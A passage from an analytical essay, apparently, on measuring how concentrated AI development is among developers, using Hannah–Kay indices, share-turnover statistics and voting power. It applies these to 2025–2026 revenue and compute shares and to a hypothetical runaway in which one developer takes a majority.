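*Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) equates these indices with the Hill numbers that ecologists use to measure diversity. When a = 2, the index is the effective number used so far. As a grows without limit, the index approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

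For the five-developer example and a power of 5, the sum is 0.00243 + 0.00098 + 0.00032 + 0.00008 + 0.00001, or about 0.0038. Raising that to the power of −¼ gives 4.02.

| Power | Effective number | Leader's part of the sum | Leader's share implied by the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.44 | 40% | 22.5–47.4% |
| 5 | 4.02 | 64% | 24.8–32.8% |
| 10 | 3.74 | 85% | 26.7–30.5% |
| No limit | 3.33 | 100% | 30% |

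The ranges in the last column come from the same reasoning as before, which Aw and Rosenberg extend to every power above 1. A higher power gives a much narrower range for the leader's share. It also distinguishes between the two markets that both have an HHI of 2,500. At a power of 10, the market with four equal actors still counts as having 4 actors, while the market where one actor has half and tiny actors share the rest counts as having 2.2.

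For any given power, the leader's percentage of the sum equals its chance of winning in Tullock's contest formula, because both calculations raise the leader's share to that power and divide it by the total of all shares raised to the same power. Choosing a high power therefore resembles assuming that the largest contestant is almost certain to win the prize. There is as little evidence for choosing a value of the index's exponent, *a*, as there was for choosing Tullock's exponent, *r*.

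Powers near 1 give small actors more weight. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) favours entropy, a measure of this kind, partly because the HHI becomes tiny and hard to compare when there are many participants. Taking the HHI's reciprocal, the effective number of actors, largely solves that problem because it grows with the number of equal actors. Emphasising small actors is also the wrong choice for detecting a local takeoff.

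In practice, the Hannah–Kay indices add little information about the largest actor. Anyone who can calculate one with an exponent of 10 already knows the leader's share and could report it directly. The indices would be useful if a company or government agreed to publish an index but not the shares behind it.

### Measuring turnover

All these statistics describe a single date, and none would change if two firms swapped shares. Turnover measures compare two dates. The simplest counts changes in rank. Another, which Stephen Hymer and Peter Pashigian applied to industries in 1962, adds up the absolute change in each firm's share. Half of that sum is the percentage of the market that has moved from firms that lost share to firms that gained it.

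At the start of 2026, Anthropic had 30 percent of the two leading companies' combined revenue and OpenAI had 70 percent. By August, Anthropic had 62 percent and OpenAI had 38 percent. Each share changed by 32 percentage points, so the absolute changes sum to 64 points, and turnover is half that sum, or 32 points.

| Period | Turnover | New leader | Change in two-firm HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 points | no | −1,600 |
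| January to August 2026 | 32 points | yes | −520 |
| August to October 2026 | under 1 point | no | almost none |

Turnover in 2026 was more than twice that of the year before, but the change in the HHI was only a third as large. The number of rank changes can also mislead. About 25 percent of chatbot visits shifted between services in the year to May 2026, yet ChatGPT ranked first at the start and end of that period.

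Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that digital markets are prone to such shifts because products are often free, switching is easy and customers use several services at once. He cites the growth of Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable. His argument is reassuring about lasting control of sales, but less so about control of compute, which developers commit to years ahead.

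Measuring turnover requires two sets of shares counted the same way, and Thomas doubts that even one complete set exists for AI models. A change of accounting method alone can produce apparent turnover. If an analyst used OpenAI's own figure for August and, for October, its $70 billion figure calculated by Anthropic's method, they would find 8 points of turnover where there had been almost none.

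Estimation errors in either year also count as turnover. Epoch AI's median estimates imply turnover of 7 percent in the five developers' compute during 2025, as OpenAI passed DeepMind and Anthropic passed Meta. If DeepMind's compute at the end of 2024 was at the top of its estimated range, the figure would be 18 percent. For compute, turnover is therefore much less reliable than the HHI.

### The statistics during a runaway

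The earlier example of hyperbolic growth allows a direct comparison, again with the leader ten years from its singularity.

| Years elapsed | Leader's share | HHI | Leader's Banzhaf power | Turnover per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2,250 | 33% | – |
| 5 | 36% | 2,530 | 38% | 1.5 points |
| 7.5 | 45% | 3,040 | 64% | 3.6 points |
| 9 | 61% | 4,280 | 100% | 10 points |
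| 9.9 | 92% | 8,560 | 100% | 35 points |

The leader gains its majority after about 8.1 years, when the HHI is 3,350. An observer who saw only the index could not be sure of the majority until the HHI passed 5,000, more than a year later. An observer who measured only the leader's lead in years would see no change, because the runner-up stays two years behind throughout.

The leader's voting power rises earlier than the HHI. After 7.5 years the leader needs just one partner, even the smallest, to form a majority, while all its rivals must unite to stop it. Measuring voting power is useful only if holding a majority of the resource matters, and it requires a good estimate of every developer's share.

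Turnover in the first nine years is unremarkable, and the ranking never changes. The two AI companies' revenue shares moved far more between January and August 2026. The runaway differs in that the same developer gains in every period, and its gains keep getting larger. An analyst can see this only in a series of shares that names each developer.
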